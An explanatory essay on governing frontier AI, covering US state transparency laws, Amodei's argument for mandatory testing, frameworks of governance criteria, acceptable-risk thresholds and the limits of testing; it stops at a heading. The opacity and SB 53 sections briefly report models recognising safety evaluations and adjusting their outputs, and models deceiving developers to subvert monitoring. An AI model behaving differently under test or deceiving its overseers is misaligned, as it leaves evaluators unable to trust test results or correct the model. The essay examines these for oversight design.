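# Criteria for governing powerful AI beyond transparency, and the trade-offs between them

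## What transparency rules require, and where they fall short

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Since 2025, a growing part of AI governance has concerned them. The American states that have passed laws for these companies began with transparency. Their laws require a developer to disclose how it manages the gravest risks, what its tests found and which serious incidents it has had.

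Disclosure is one of several conditions that a regime, meaning the rules, institutions and enforcement powers together, might have to meet. People also want the models to be safe, someone independent to check what developers claim, someone to answer for bad decisions, and someone able to halt a dangerous system. They may ask who gave the decision-makers their authority, whether a few companies or officials are gaining unchecked power, and who gets the benefits and bears the burdens. These conditions are governance criteria, and the tools for meeting them, such as audits, fines, licences and published reports, are instruments.

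### The three state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that align it with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It goes further than the two earlier laws by requiring a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

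All three use a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which the rules apply. In the Californian text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company can tell in advance whether it will cross these thresholds, but they measure size, which is only a rough guide to danger. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

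"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes discrimination, job losses, harms that build up over many small events, and any lawful activity of the federal government.

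A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan called a "frontier AI framework". Among other things, the plan describes the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model potentially catastrophic and the safeguards it then applies. It also describes how the company protects its model weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. Before or at the release of each new model, the company must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

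Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that loses its weights to a foreign intelligence service need not report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. A model's deception of its developer to subvert monitoring counts even without an injury, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

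The main differences, from the statutes and the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (registration); January 1, 2028 (frameworks, audits) |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
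| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| State's first yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

Much of this information never reaches the public. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify what they cut. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the yearly summaries will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

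Registration in New York and Illinois differs from licensing because neither state gives its regulator authority to turn a developer away if its model is dangerous. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires the same information.

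The New York State Senate passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The amended text has no such prohibition.

Congress could also override all three laws. A bipartisan draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in June 2026 would preempt, or override, state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

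### Why lawmakers started with disclosure

The argument for requiring disclosure first is that too little was known about AI's risks to write detailed rules. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the company's version of this argument in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic thought AI might one day help produce biological weapons or misbehave autonomously on a disastrous scale, but nobody knew quite what form the risks would take, how to test for them or which safeguards would work. A detailed statute written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

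The case for disclosure draws on two older ideas. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that regulators often lack the dispersed information they need to settle complicated trade-offs. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until the technology has become hard to control. Disclosure is a temporary way to manage both problems. It costs developers comparatively little, and the evidence it yields can later support narrower, better-targeted rules. Anthropic supported all three state laws for these reasons.

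California's path was similar. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and turned to a group of experts, who published the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The group argued for "trust but verify", meaning that the state should rely on what developers disclose if others have some way to check it. The report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 the following month to incorporate its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The legislature also justified the bill on the practical grounds that leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

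SB 53 does more to encourage trust in developers' statements than to verify them. It protects whistleblowers and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it requires developers only to describe their own approach to using third parties for evaluation, which Latham & Watkins calls a self-described policy commitment rather than a mandate to audit. Illinois adds an audit requirement and gives auditors access to unredacted documents, but the auditors assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, not whether its model is safe.

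### Amodei's argument for binding rules

Amodei now thinks disclosure alone is no longer enough. His argument has four premises, some more important than others.

He starts by claiming that transparency was always provisional. In his view, it suited a period when the risks were vague and was meant to prepare for more precise legislation once they became definite. Someone who values openness for its own sake could reject this view of its purpose and still accept the rest of his argument.

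He then claims that the risks are now definite. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cybersecurity abilities, he says, created the potential to disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He is more tentative about the other dangers, writing that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind".

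The third premise is that Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from a toy to something that changes the balance of power between states. Amodei worries that even the current early measures are at least a year behind the technology. The fourth is an analogy with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if badly designed. Governments test such products and keep unsafe ones off the market. He concludes that frontier models should undergo mandatory testing by qualified third parties, and that government should be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic published a legislative proposal to that effect alongside the essay.

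The second premise is the weak point. It is well supported for cyberattacks, but he also wants testing for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for these he still relies largely on forecasts. In 2024 he considered forecasts too thin a basis for legislation. For these risks, his case therefore depends on the premise about speed, since a legislature that waits for evidence of each danger will act too late. But he could have made that argument in 2024 too. Developers and evaluators may now have a better idea of what to test for than they did then. If so, the case for mandatory testing is stronger than the case for any particular standard a model must pass.

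The evidence also did not arrive as originally planned. When Amodei wrote, only California's law was in force, and its first yearly summary of incidents was still months away. He relies instead on the observed abilities of one model, built by his own company, Anthropic. Anthropic would have to obey the rules he proposes, which counts in his favour, but the fixed costs of testing would burden smaller rivals more.

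A frontier model may be harder to inspect than an aircraft. Aviation inspectors can generally find out whether an aircraft is airworthy, and it does not fly differently because they are watching. How much examiners can learn about a model depends on why the facts are hidden from them.

### Six forms of opacity

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Tony Rost, 2026) compares six oversight arrangements, most of them already applied to AI. It uses the comparison to distinguish six reasons why an overseer may be unable to see what it needs to see.

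*Proprietary opacity* is ordinary secrecy, and forced disclosure solves it. For example, some American courts use a statistical tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The tool is simple enough for any reviewer with statistical training to assess, but its maker treats the method as a trade secret.

*Complexity opacity* comes from volume. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its staff can review each device individually, but the whole portfolio strains an agency that has lost about 15% of its workforce. Additional documents do not help much if staff have no time to read them. The agency can set priorities, but whatever it ranks lowest will go unexamined.

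*Regulatory opacity* arises between the writing of a law and its application. The European Union's AI Act uses terms such as "fairness" and "human oversight", which European standards bodies turn into technical specifications. This can hide political choices in engineering documents. Opening up the standards process partly addresses the problem.

*Epistemic opacity* means that the field lacks a suitable method of verification. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. An AI evaluation can show that a model has a capability, but failing to find one does not prove that the model lacks it.

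*Adversarial opacity* occurs when a system reacts to being examined. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their outputs. A developer could publish every result of such a test in good faith and still mislead readers, because the model behaved differently in the test than in use.

*Self-referential opacity* occurs when a developer sets its own standards, runs its own tests and interprets the results. In May 2025, Anthropic revised its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and outside observers thought that several commitments had become weaker. They could read the new text, but no outside body had the standing to object or demand a justification.

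Rost draws the main boundary after the epistemic form because in the last two cases the governed party either adapts to disclosure or controls what the disclosure means. The classification is less tidy than that boundary suggests, since Rost also concludes that disclosure cannot fix epistemic opacity because no reform makes capabilities countable. On that reading, disclosure fixes secrecy, partly helps with complexity and delegated standards, and fails for the rest. Rost offers the scheme as a hypothesis, built by one analyst from six cases, and a single regime can have several forms of opacity at once.

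California's SB 53 removes some proprietary secrecy. It also means that developers are no longer solely responsible for holding themselves to their published frameworks, since the state can penalise them for violations. But each developer still chooses the thresholds in its framework and can change them, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The duty to report incidents covers adversarial behaviour by a model, but it begins only when the developer discovers the deception, so undetected deception goes unreported.

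### A published failure

Suppose a large frontier developer finds in testing that its new model gives expert-level help with building a biological weapon, and that the safeguards fail to prevent this. Under SB 53, the developer can release the model once it has published a summary of the assessment and its result. It may redact details that would endanger the public, but it may not lie about the risk.

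A developer's own framework might forbid the release, and releasing the model anyway would then be a violation that could bring a fine. But the developer could revise the framework first. Other laws may also apply, since the New York and Illinois statutes expressly leave existing duties and remedies in place, but people mostly sue after harm has occurred.

Publishing the report might still change the outcome, since customers could cancel contracts, employees could protest, or a legislator could call a hearing. But they would need both the power and the time to act, and the law allows the report to appear on the day of release. If the model is open-weight, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

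In this example, the published report has worked as designed, and the regime meets the transparency criterion but not the safety criterion. Meeting the safety criterion would require a different kind of rule, such as the prohibition on release in New York's original bill, and a test result that someone other than the developer has reason to believe.

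## Lists of governance criteria and how existing regimes score

There is no agreed full list of governance criteria. Existing lists differ largely because some start from a future technology and what it would change, some from political theory, and others from the measures that governments already take.

### Starting from superintelligence

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence may arrive this century. By superintelligence they mean AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive abilities and could do almost all human work, including research. They ask which qualities, or "desiderata", policy would need more than it needs them today.

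The three authors do not try to settle disagreements about what policy is for. They call their approach a "vector field". In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point of a space. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way someone who holds that position should shift if superintelligence is coming. If X is the weight that a person now gives to some goal, such as economic equality, and Y is the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring, then the person should give the goal a new weight, f_Y(X). A socialist and a libertarian start with very different values of X and may well end with different ones, but if f adds something to X, both move the same way. The method works only if f has some such pattern, because otherwise one would have to work out the answer separately for every ideology.

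Their derivation of "universal benefit" begins with the claim that building superintelligence carries a risk of human extinction. Everyone alive bears that risk, including people with no say in the project, such as a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Fairness requires people who endanger others for gain to compensate them. A factory owner can usually pay for the damage after an accident, but after an extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. Developers therefore owe compensation for the risk itself, and the natural way to provide it is to give everyone they endanger a share of the benefits if all goes well.

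This argument persuades only people who give fairness some weight, because if X is zero, f_Y(X) is zero too. But Bostrom and colleagues have other arguments for much the same conclusion. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor, so even selfish people would mostly benefit from agreeing beforehand to redistribute some of the gains. And if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it could give every person $40,000 a year, so ending poverty would take very little generosity. Bostrom and colleagues also caution that charging innovators for the risks they create, without rewarding them for wider benefits, could discourage useful work.

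They derive twelve desiderata in four groups:

- **Efficiency** concerns the size of the pie. It covers safe AI, progress fast enough to benefit people now alive, limited disruption, and the ability to take drastic measures, such as worldwide surveillance, if a failure of coordination would otherwise be catastrophic.
- **Allocation** covers universal benefit, a small guaranteed share of resources for values that are cheap to satisfy, and enough continuity that wealth and power do not concentrate or change hands more than necessary.
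- **Population** concerns digital minds, which might be able to suffer and which, if they could vote, someone could copy in huge numbers to win an election.
- **Process** covers wisdom and technical understanding, quick decisions, and rules that can adapt.

The list by Bostrom and colleagues omits legitimacy and accountability, which they discuss only as norms that advanced AI might undermine. For example, a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would make consent a poor test of whether a deal was acceptable. The list omits these criteria because the method identifies only goals whose importance changes. The list alone is therefore not enough to judge a regime, and Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that it is complete.

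Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, later applied criteria of this kind to specific proposals for developing artificial general intelligence. He accepts that no structure can achieve every goal, and adds practical tests: whether an arrangement would hold together under strain, whether powerful actors would support it, and whether anyone could set it up in time. In one comparison, he uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (greatest possible inequality), to compare a company open to investors worldwide with a project nationalised by the United States. Global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while the nationalised project scores about 0.96 because 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake in it.

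The result depends on which people are counted. Bostrom assumes that all Americans would have equal stakes in the national project, so counting only Americans would reverse the order. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) argue that every framework contains such value judgements, both in what it measures and in how it weights the parts, and that analysts should at least make them explicit.

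### Starting from political theory

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) also uses the six oversight arrangements that gave rise to the six forms of opacity to test six conditions for rightful authority. The paper bases legitimacy, subsidiarity and non-domination on the legal scholar Mattias Kumm's principles for authority beyond the state, accountability on the work of Mark Bovens, and resilience on Francis Fukuyama's study of how institutions decay. Corrigibility, or the power to stop, comes from AI safety research; institutions staffed by people have never needed a technical guarantee that someone can switch them off.

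| Dimension | Test question, in brief |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do decision-makers give public reasons that the people under their authority could reasonably accept? |
| Accountability | Can an independent body learn what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences, and has it done so? |
| Corrigibility | Does anyone outside have enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the AI system? |
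| Non-domination | Can affected people effectively contest decisions about them? |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works, with room for self-government where appropriate? |
| Institutional resilience | Are there enough back-ups for the arrangement to weaken gradually under stress instead of collapsing? |

Rost treats all six conditions as necessary. He acknowledges that the list leaves out distributive justice and the value of democratic participation in itself. The list also has no separate condition for safety, so a regime could meet all six and still accept a high risk of disaster, provided it did so openly, with public support and with the means to change course.

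### Thirty-six ratings

Rost rated each arrangement on each dimension as strong, adequate, strained or failing. "Strained" means the arrangement partly meets the condition but has weaknesses it cannot fix without reform. "Failing" means it does not meet the core of the condition and has no working way to do so.

For example, Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "strong" for accountability. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions on medical devices and keeps a database of adverse events. People can demand explanations through advisory committees and congressional hearings, and the agency can order recalls. Rost concedes that another analyst might choose "adequate", because the FDA relies heavily on manufacturers' reports once a device is on the market.

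The table is ordered by the gap between the AI system's abilities and its overseers', from smallest to largest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, is included only as a possible model for governing AI.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
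| FDA rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| European Union's AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| IAEA nuclear safeguards (analogy) | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

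The UK institute fails on corrigibility because it tests frontier models but cannot demand access to them, require changes or block a release. The voluntary commitments score slightly higher because developers can correct their own systems and have sometimes delayed releases. This difference is hard to defend, since the test question is about authority outside the developer, and the companies whose models the institute tests can also correct their own systems. Rost acknowledges that a reviewer could reasonably change the commitments' rating to "failing".

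The bottom row will also cover less of American practice as the New York and Illinois laws take effect. By Rost's indicators, these laws improve legitimacy, because elected legislatures passed them, and accountability, because states can penalise violations. They do little for corrigibility, because they don't authorise any agency to halt a model on the grounds that it is dangerous.

### Why legitimacy and non-domination strain most

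Non-domination is strained or failing in five of the six arrangements, and legitimacy in four. Accountability, corrigibility and resilience are each strained or failing in three, and subsidiarity in one.

Rost attributes the pattern to how much overseers and the public need to understand. Legitimacy requires the most understanding, because the reasons for a decision must make sense to everyone it binds, not only to experts. People who want to contest a decision must at least know what is being done to them. But a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how a model works, and a back-up institution is useful even if its staff cannot follow the technical details. Accountability requires both understanding and power, which may be why its ratings vary so widely.

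Several safeguards depend on what Rost calls cognitive comparability, a roughly equal level of understanding between those who govern and those they govern. Losing it would weaken all of them at once. Even if a central bank explains its decisions poorly, legislators can see whether inflation is on target, so they can still question its leaders and replace them. Rost contrasts this with a hypothetical superintelligent authority whose performance nobody else could judge. A legislature would understand little of its explanations and would not know when to impose sanctions.

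The ratings give this explanation only weak support. The COMPAS sentencing tool is simple, yet its use is rated as strained on both legitimacy and non-domination, because of trade secrecy and because defendants have few ways to challenge it. Nuclear safeguards are rated as strained on non-domination largely because the five permanent members of the UN Security Council keep weapons that others may not acquire. Neither problem comes from a system being too advanced to understand. Legitimacy is also only one case ahead of three other dimensions, so a single changed rating would close the gap. Rost accepts that both conditions may be harder to meet wherever governments delegate power, with or without AI.

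Rost devised the framework and made all 36 ratings alone, marking three as borderline. Six cases are too few to establish a cause. The most serious limitation is that the most capable systems in the sample have some of the weakest institutions overseeing them. The FDA has been a regulator since 1906, while the voluntary commitments date from 2023. Ordering the cases by the maturity of their institutions would fit the ratings about as well as ordering them by the capability of the AI. Without the nuclear analogy and the voluntary commitments, the remaining cases have, in order, 3, 1, 3 and 4 strained or failing ratings, which shows no clear trend.

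Telling the two explanations apart would require cases such as a highly capable system under a mature regulator, or a simple one that only its makers govern. Until someone studies such cases, the individual ratings are more useful than the overall pattern, because Rost gives evidence for each that readers can dispute.

### An inventory of national readiness

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is closer to an inventory of what governments have in place. Its writing group, based at Chinese universities and institutes, looked for public evidence of how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI outside military use. The evidence runs to August 31, 2026. The framework has six dimensions:

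- institutions and organisation, such as laws, regulators and budgets;
- the technical ability to test models and make them safe;
- verification that developers honour their commitments and obey the rules;
- monitoring of risks, with warnings and emergency response;
- accountability and "ecosystem governance", which includes responsibility for AI agents, open-weight models and supply chains;
- international coordination and capacity building.

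These break down into 22 indicators and then into 130 yes-or-no items. The answers place a country in one of five tiers on each indicator. For laws and policies, the top tier requires, among other things, AI legislation across sectors, binding duties for general-purpose models and an official decision against a specific AI product. A national strategy and a set of ethical standards are enough only for the fourth tier.

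In the World Internet Conference's assessment, about two-thirds of the countries reach the top two tiers for setting and updating standards, but only about a quarter do so for incident reporting and about a fifth for limiting risks and controlling deployment. The Conference publishes no overall country scores or rankings. It counts an item as absent when researchers find no public evidence of it, so a secretive government may look less prepared than it is.

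### What the lists share

All three lists include some ability to intervene. Bostrom and colleagues want fast, decisive government and the means to prevent a catastrophe, Rost asks who can halt a system, and the World Internet Conference looks for powers to suspend or withdraw one. All three also value institutions that can cope with shocks.

The lists agree less on the other criteria. Bostrom and colleagues and the Conference both have a heading for safety, but Rost does not. Rost and the Conference have one for accountability, and only the Conference has one for verification. Only Rost has headings for legitimacy and subsidiarity, although the Conference counts public consultations. The "continuity" desideratum, which discourages needless concentration of power, partly covers non-domination. Only Bostrom and colleagues include the welfare of digital minds or require that everyone share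 in the benefits. Carvão and colleagues score policies on safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust and industrial policy, most of which have no heading on the other lists.

Many of these entries are tools, such as antitrust law, which is meant to limit market power. Most of the Conference's 130 items are also tools, including licences, audits, registers and reporting channels. Under one item, a licence and a mere filing duty like New York's count the same. Counting tools shows which ones a government has, but not whether they achieve their purpose, since a country can have a reporting channel that nobody uses.

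Setting the instruments aside leaves seven criteria: safety and security, independent checking, accountability, the power to stop, legitimacy, limits on concentrated power, and a fair spread of benefits and costs. Safety comes first because catastrophic harm is the main reason lawmakers single out frontier developers. Independent checking is arguably an instrument, since few people want audits for their own sake, but without it outsiders have only the developer's word that a model is safe. Accountability and the power to stop determine whether anyone can act on what the checks reveal. Legitimacy and limits on concentrated power concern who holds that authority and who can contest its use. A fair spread of benefits and costs is needed because a regime could meet all the other criteria and still leave people like the girl in Azerbaijan exposed to the risks without any of the benefits.

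Subsidiarity and resilience are more about how to build and enforce a regime than about what it should achieve. The speed of progress matters mainly because meeting the other criteria may slow it. The welfare of digital minds depends on whether AI systems can have experiences, which is a separate subject.

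## Safety and security: how much risk is acceptable

A frontier model that can help a chemist design a medicine may also help someone design a poison, so a regime that allowed no risk would give up much of what makes the models useful. A safety criterion therefore needs a stated limit on the risk of severe harm, where risk combines a harm's likelihood and severity. A regime meets the criterion by keeping risk below that limit. California's SB 53 leaves each developer to choose the limit.

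### Thresholds and safeguards

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on risk from limits on capability. A risk threshold defines how likely a particular harm must be to count as unacceptable. For example, it might prohibit releasing a model that raises the yearly chance of a biological attack killing 1,000 people by more than one in a million. A capability threshold is a model ability that triggers stricter duties, such as being able to guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Safeguards are the measures the developer must then have in place, such as filters on dangerous answers or identity checks on customers.

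Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend working backwards from the harm. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, then builds a risk model that traces the paths from a capability to deaths or damage. It uses the risk model to estimate the capability level at which risk would exceed the threshold, and this level becomes the capability threshold. It also estimates which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Compute thresholds, such as the 10^26 operations in the state laws, only identify which models need closer examination.

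Fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a valuable model ready to sell, that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable. But the company then has a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk, which is easy to defend because there are so few past incidents to check it against. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate how much the model helps with each step of a biological attack, from acquiring the agent to producing it and releasing it. Koessler and colleagues still think risk estimates are too unreliable to determine decisions, and would use them only to help set capability thresholds.

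*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers mostly use capability thresholds, but in different ways. Meta uses its thresholds to stop a release or further development, and describes safeguards only in general terms. Anthropic and OpenAI attach specific safety and security standards to each threshold. Developers often leave out a safety margin, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one to allow for weak testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. They also tend to judge one risk at a time, and their frameworks rarely explain how a model's risks add up or whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out its release.

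### A chance of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a model has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing an event that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 a year.

This average is far below the number of people killed in road accidents, but it combines very rare years in which a million people die with all the other years, in which nobody does.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) deals with this by setting separate limits for individuals and for large accidents. ONR's consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets the limit for a person's risk of dying in a nuclear accident at 1 in 10,000 a year, above which the risk is unacceptable. Below 1 in a million a year, inspectors stop asking for improvements. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the corresponding figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million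 a year for a whole site.

The imaginary model easily passes the individual test, because if its risk fell evenly on about eight billion people, each person's chance of being killed would be about 1 in 80 million a year. But it badly fails the test for large accidents, because the event is ten times as likely as the nuclear limit allows and would kill 10,000 times as many people as the smallest accident that limit covers. Rules that limited only individual risk would therefore miss the harms that led lawmakers to single out frontier developers.

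In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B* advises aircraft makers that any failure condition likely to kill several people should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from aiming for less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together, and dividing that risk among the roughly 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft. At one accident per 10 million hours, an aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year would have a yearly accident risk of 3 in 10,000. This is higher than the risk in the AI example, but an airliner carries hundreds of people rather than a million.

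Limits for comparable harms differ enormously, as the figures collected by Koessler and colleagues show when set beside those from the two regulators:

| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable, or no longer a concern, below |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear site | 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
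| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |
| US airliner, each failure condition | Two or more deaths | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | No separate figure |

The AI example is no stricter than the loosest of these limits, even though it concerns an event 1,000 times as deadly as the one British transport regulators considered. Someone could still defend it by arguing that AI will bring much larger benefits than tunnels or chemical tankers. Greater benefits do justify a looser limit, but they are hard to measure. Maritime regulators used airline revenues to work out how much benefit outweighs one death, but the revenue from an AI model would leave out most of the value of, say, a scientific discovery.

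Any figure for acceptable risk also depends on what it covers. American regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which is roughly the sum. Separate AI limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would likewise each have to be stricter than one overall limit, as would limits for individual developers. Regulators must also choose a baseline. If each company measures only how much its model adds to the danger from the models it expects its rivals to release, all of them could behave recklessly because they expect the others to.

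Neither regulator relies on its numbers alone. ONR's figures have no legal force of their own. The operator's legal duty is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The FAA likewise treats a good calculation as some evidence of safety, though not necessarily enough, and generally does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely. Both industries have much better data than AI developers do, which is a reason to use AI risk estimates cautiously. But weak data is a poor reason to state no acceptable level of risk, because without one nobody can say what the safeguards are supposed to achieve.

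### Who has to prove what

A threshold has little effect unless someone has to show whether a model exceeds it. A law can require the regulator to show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, or require the developer to show that it is safe before releasing it. This choice matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because putting the burden of proof on the regulator then lets a possibly dangerous model through, while putting it on the developer holds back a possibly harmless one.

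British nuclear law puts the Office for Nuclear Regulation in the stronger position, because the operator has to show that its installation is safe. Nobody may run a nuclear installation without a licence, and the standard licence requires an adequate safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the installation is safe at each stage of its life. A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

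For a frontier model, the main claim might be that its release raises the yearly risk of a mass-casualty biological attack by less than one in a million. The developer might support this by arguing that the model gives novices little help they couldn't get elsewhere, that its filters catch most dangerous requests, and that nobody can steal the weights. Evidence could come from trials with volunteers and from paid attempts to defeat the filters. If a new trick defeats the filters a month later, everyone can see which part of the argument has failed and whether the rest still supports the main claim.

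ONR expects operators to disclose the weaknesses in a safety case and to offset uncertainty with caution. They must also update it after incidents, modifications and new research. Keeping it up to date would be demanding for AI developers, since connecting a model to a new tool can suddenly change what it can do. ONR also warns that writing a safety case does not make a site safe unless the operator does what the document assumes.

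Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, an essay arguing against building uncontrollable AI, similarly says that a guarantee should consist of a probability and a reason to believe it. The most convincing reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut a program down. Such proofs already work for short programs and simple properties. It is much harder to see how anyone would state "gives no useful help to terrorists" precisely enough to prove it.

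Amodei models his proposal on the FAA, but it may place the burden of proof differently. An aircraft maker has to show that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable. In his proposal, the government can block a release if the tested model is "determined" to present unacceptable risks. Read literally, this would allow a release when the tests are inconclusive. But he also writes that models should be blocked if they do not meet high standards of safety, which suggests that inconclusive tests would block a release. A statute would have to specify which rule applies.

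What ONR calls a graded approach could limit the burden on harmless models. The greater the risk, the more rigorous the demonstration of safety has to be, and where the risk is uncertain, inspectors may focus on how much harm is possible. If AI were regulated this way, only models past a capability threshold would need a full safety case. But developers would then have to show that their other models are below the threshold, and tests are least able to support that kind of claim.

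### What a clean test result proves

Failing to find a capability in testing does not prove that a model lacks it. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from a European think tank, gives the example of 100 tests designed to catch a model lying. A single lie is strong evidence that the model can lie, but finding none proves only that it did not lie in those 100 situations.

If tests were a fair random sample of real use, a model that lied in 3% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 tests without a lie, since 0.97^100 ≈ 0.05. So 100 clean results give about 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%. To have the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean results. Rates that low matter because, with millions of people using a model, a 1-in-10,000 situation would occur many times a day.

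In practice the sample is not random. Testers do not know everything a model might be able to do, and a slight change in a prompt's wording can change the model's answer. After ChatGPT's release, for example, two researchers found that asking it to repeat certain odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", produced nonsense that its developer had not anticipated. CFG reports that the British government's AI institute has therefore said it will not designate any system as "safe".

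Aviation faced a version of this problem when aircraft systems became too complex to test in every possible state. The FAA lets manufacturers rely partly on "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding errors in a system's requirements, design and construction, with more rigour where a failure would do more damage. AI developers can use parts of this process for the software around a model. It is less useful for the model itself, because training produces the model's abilities and there is no detailed design for an inspector to check.

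### Models that recognise tests

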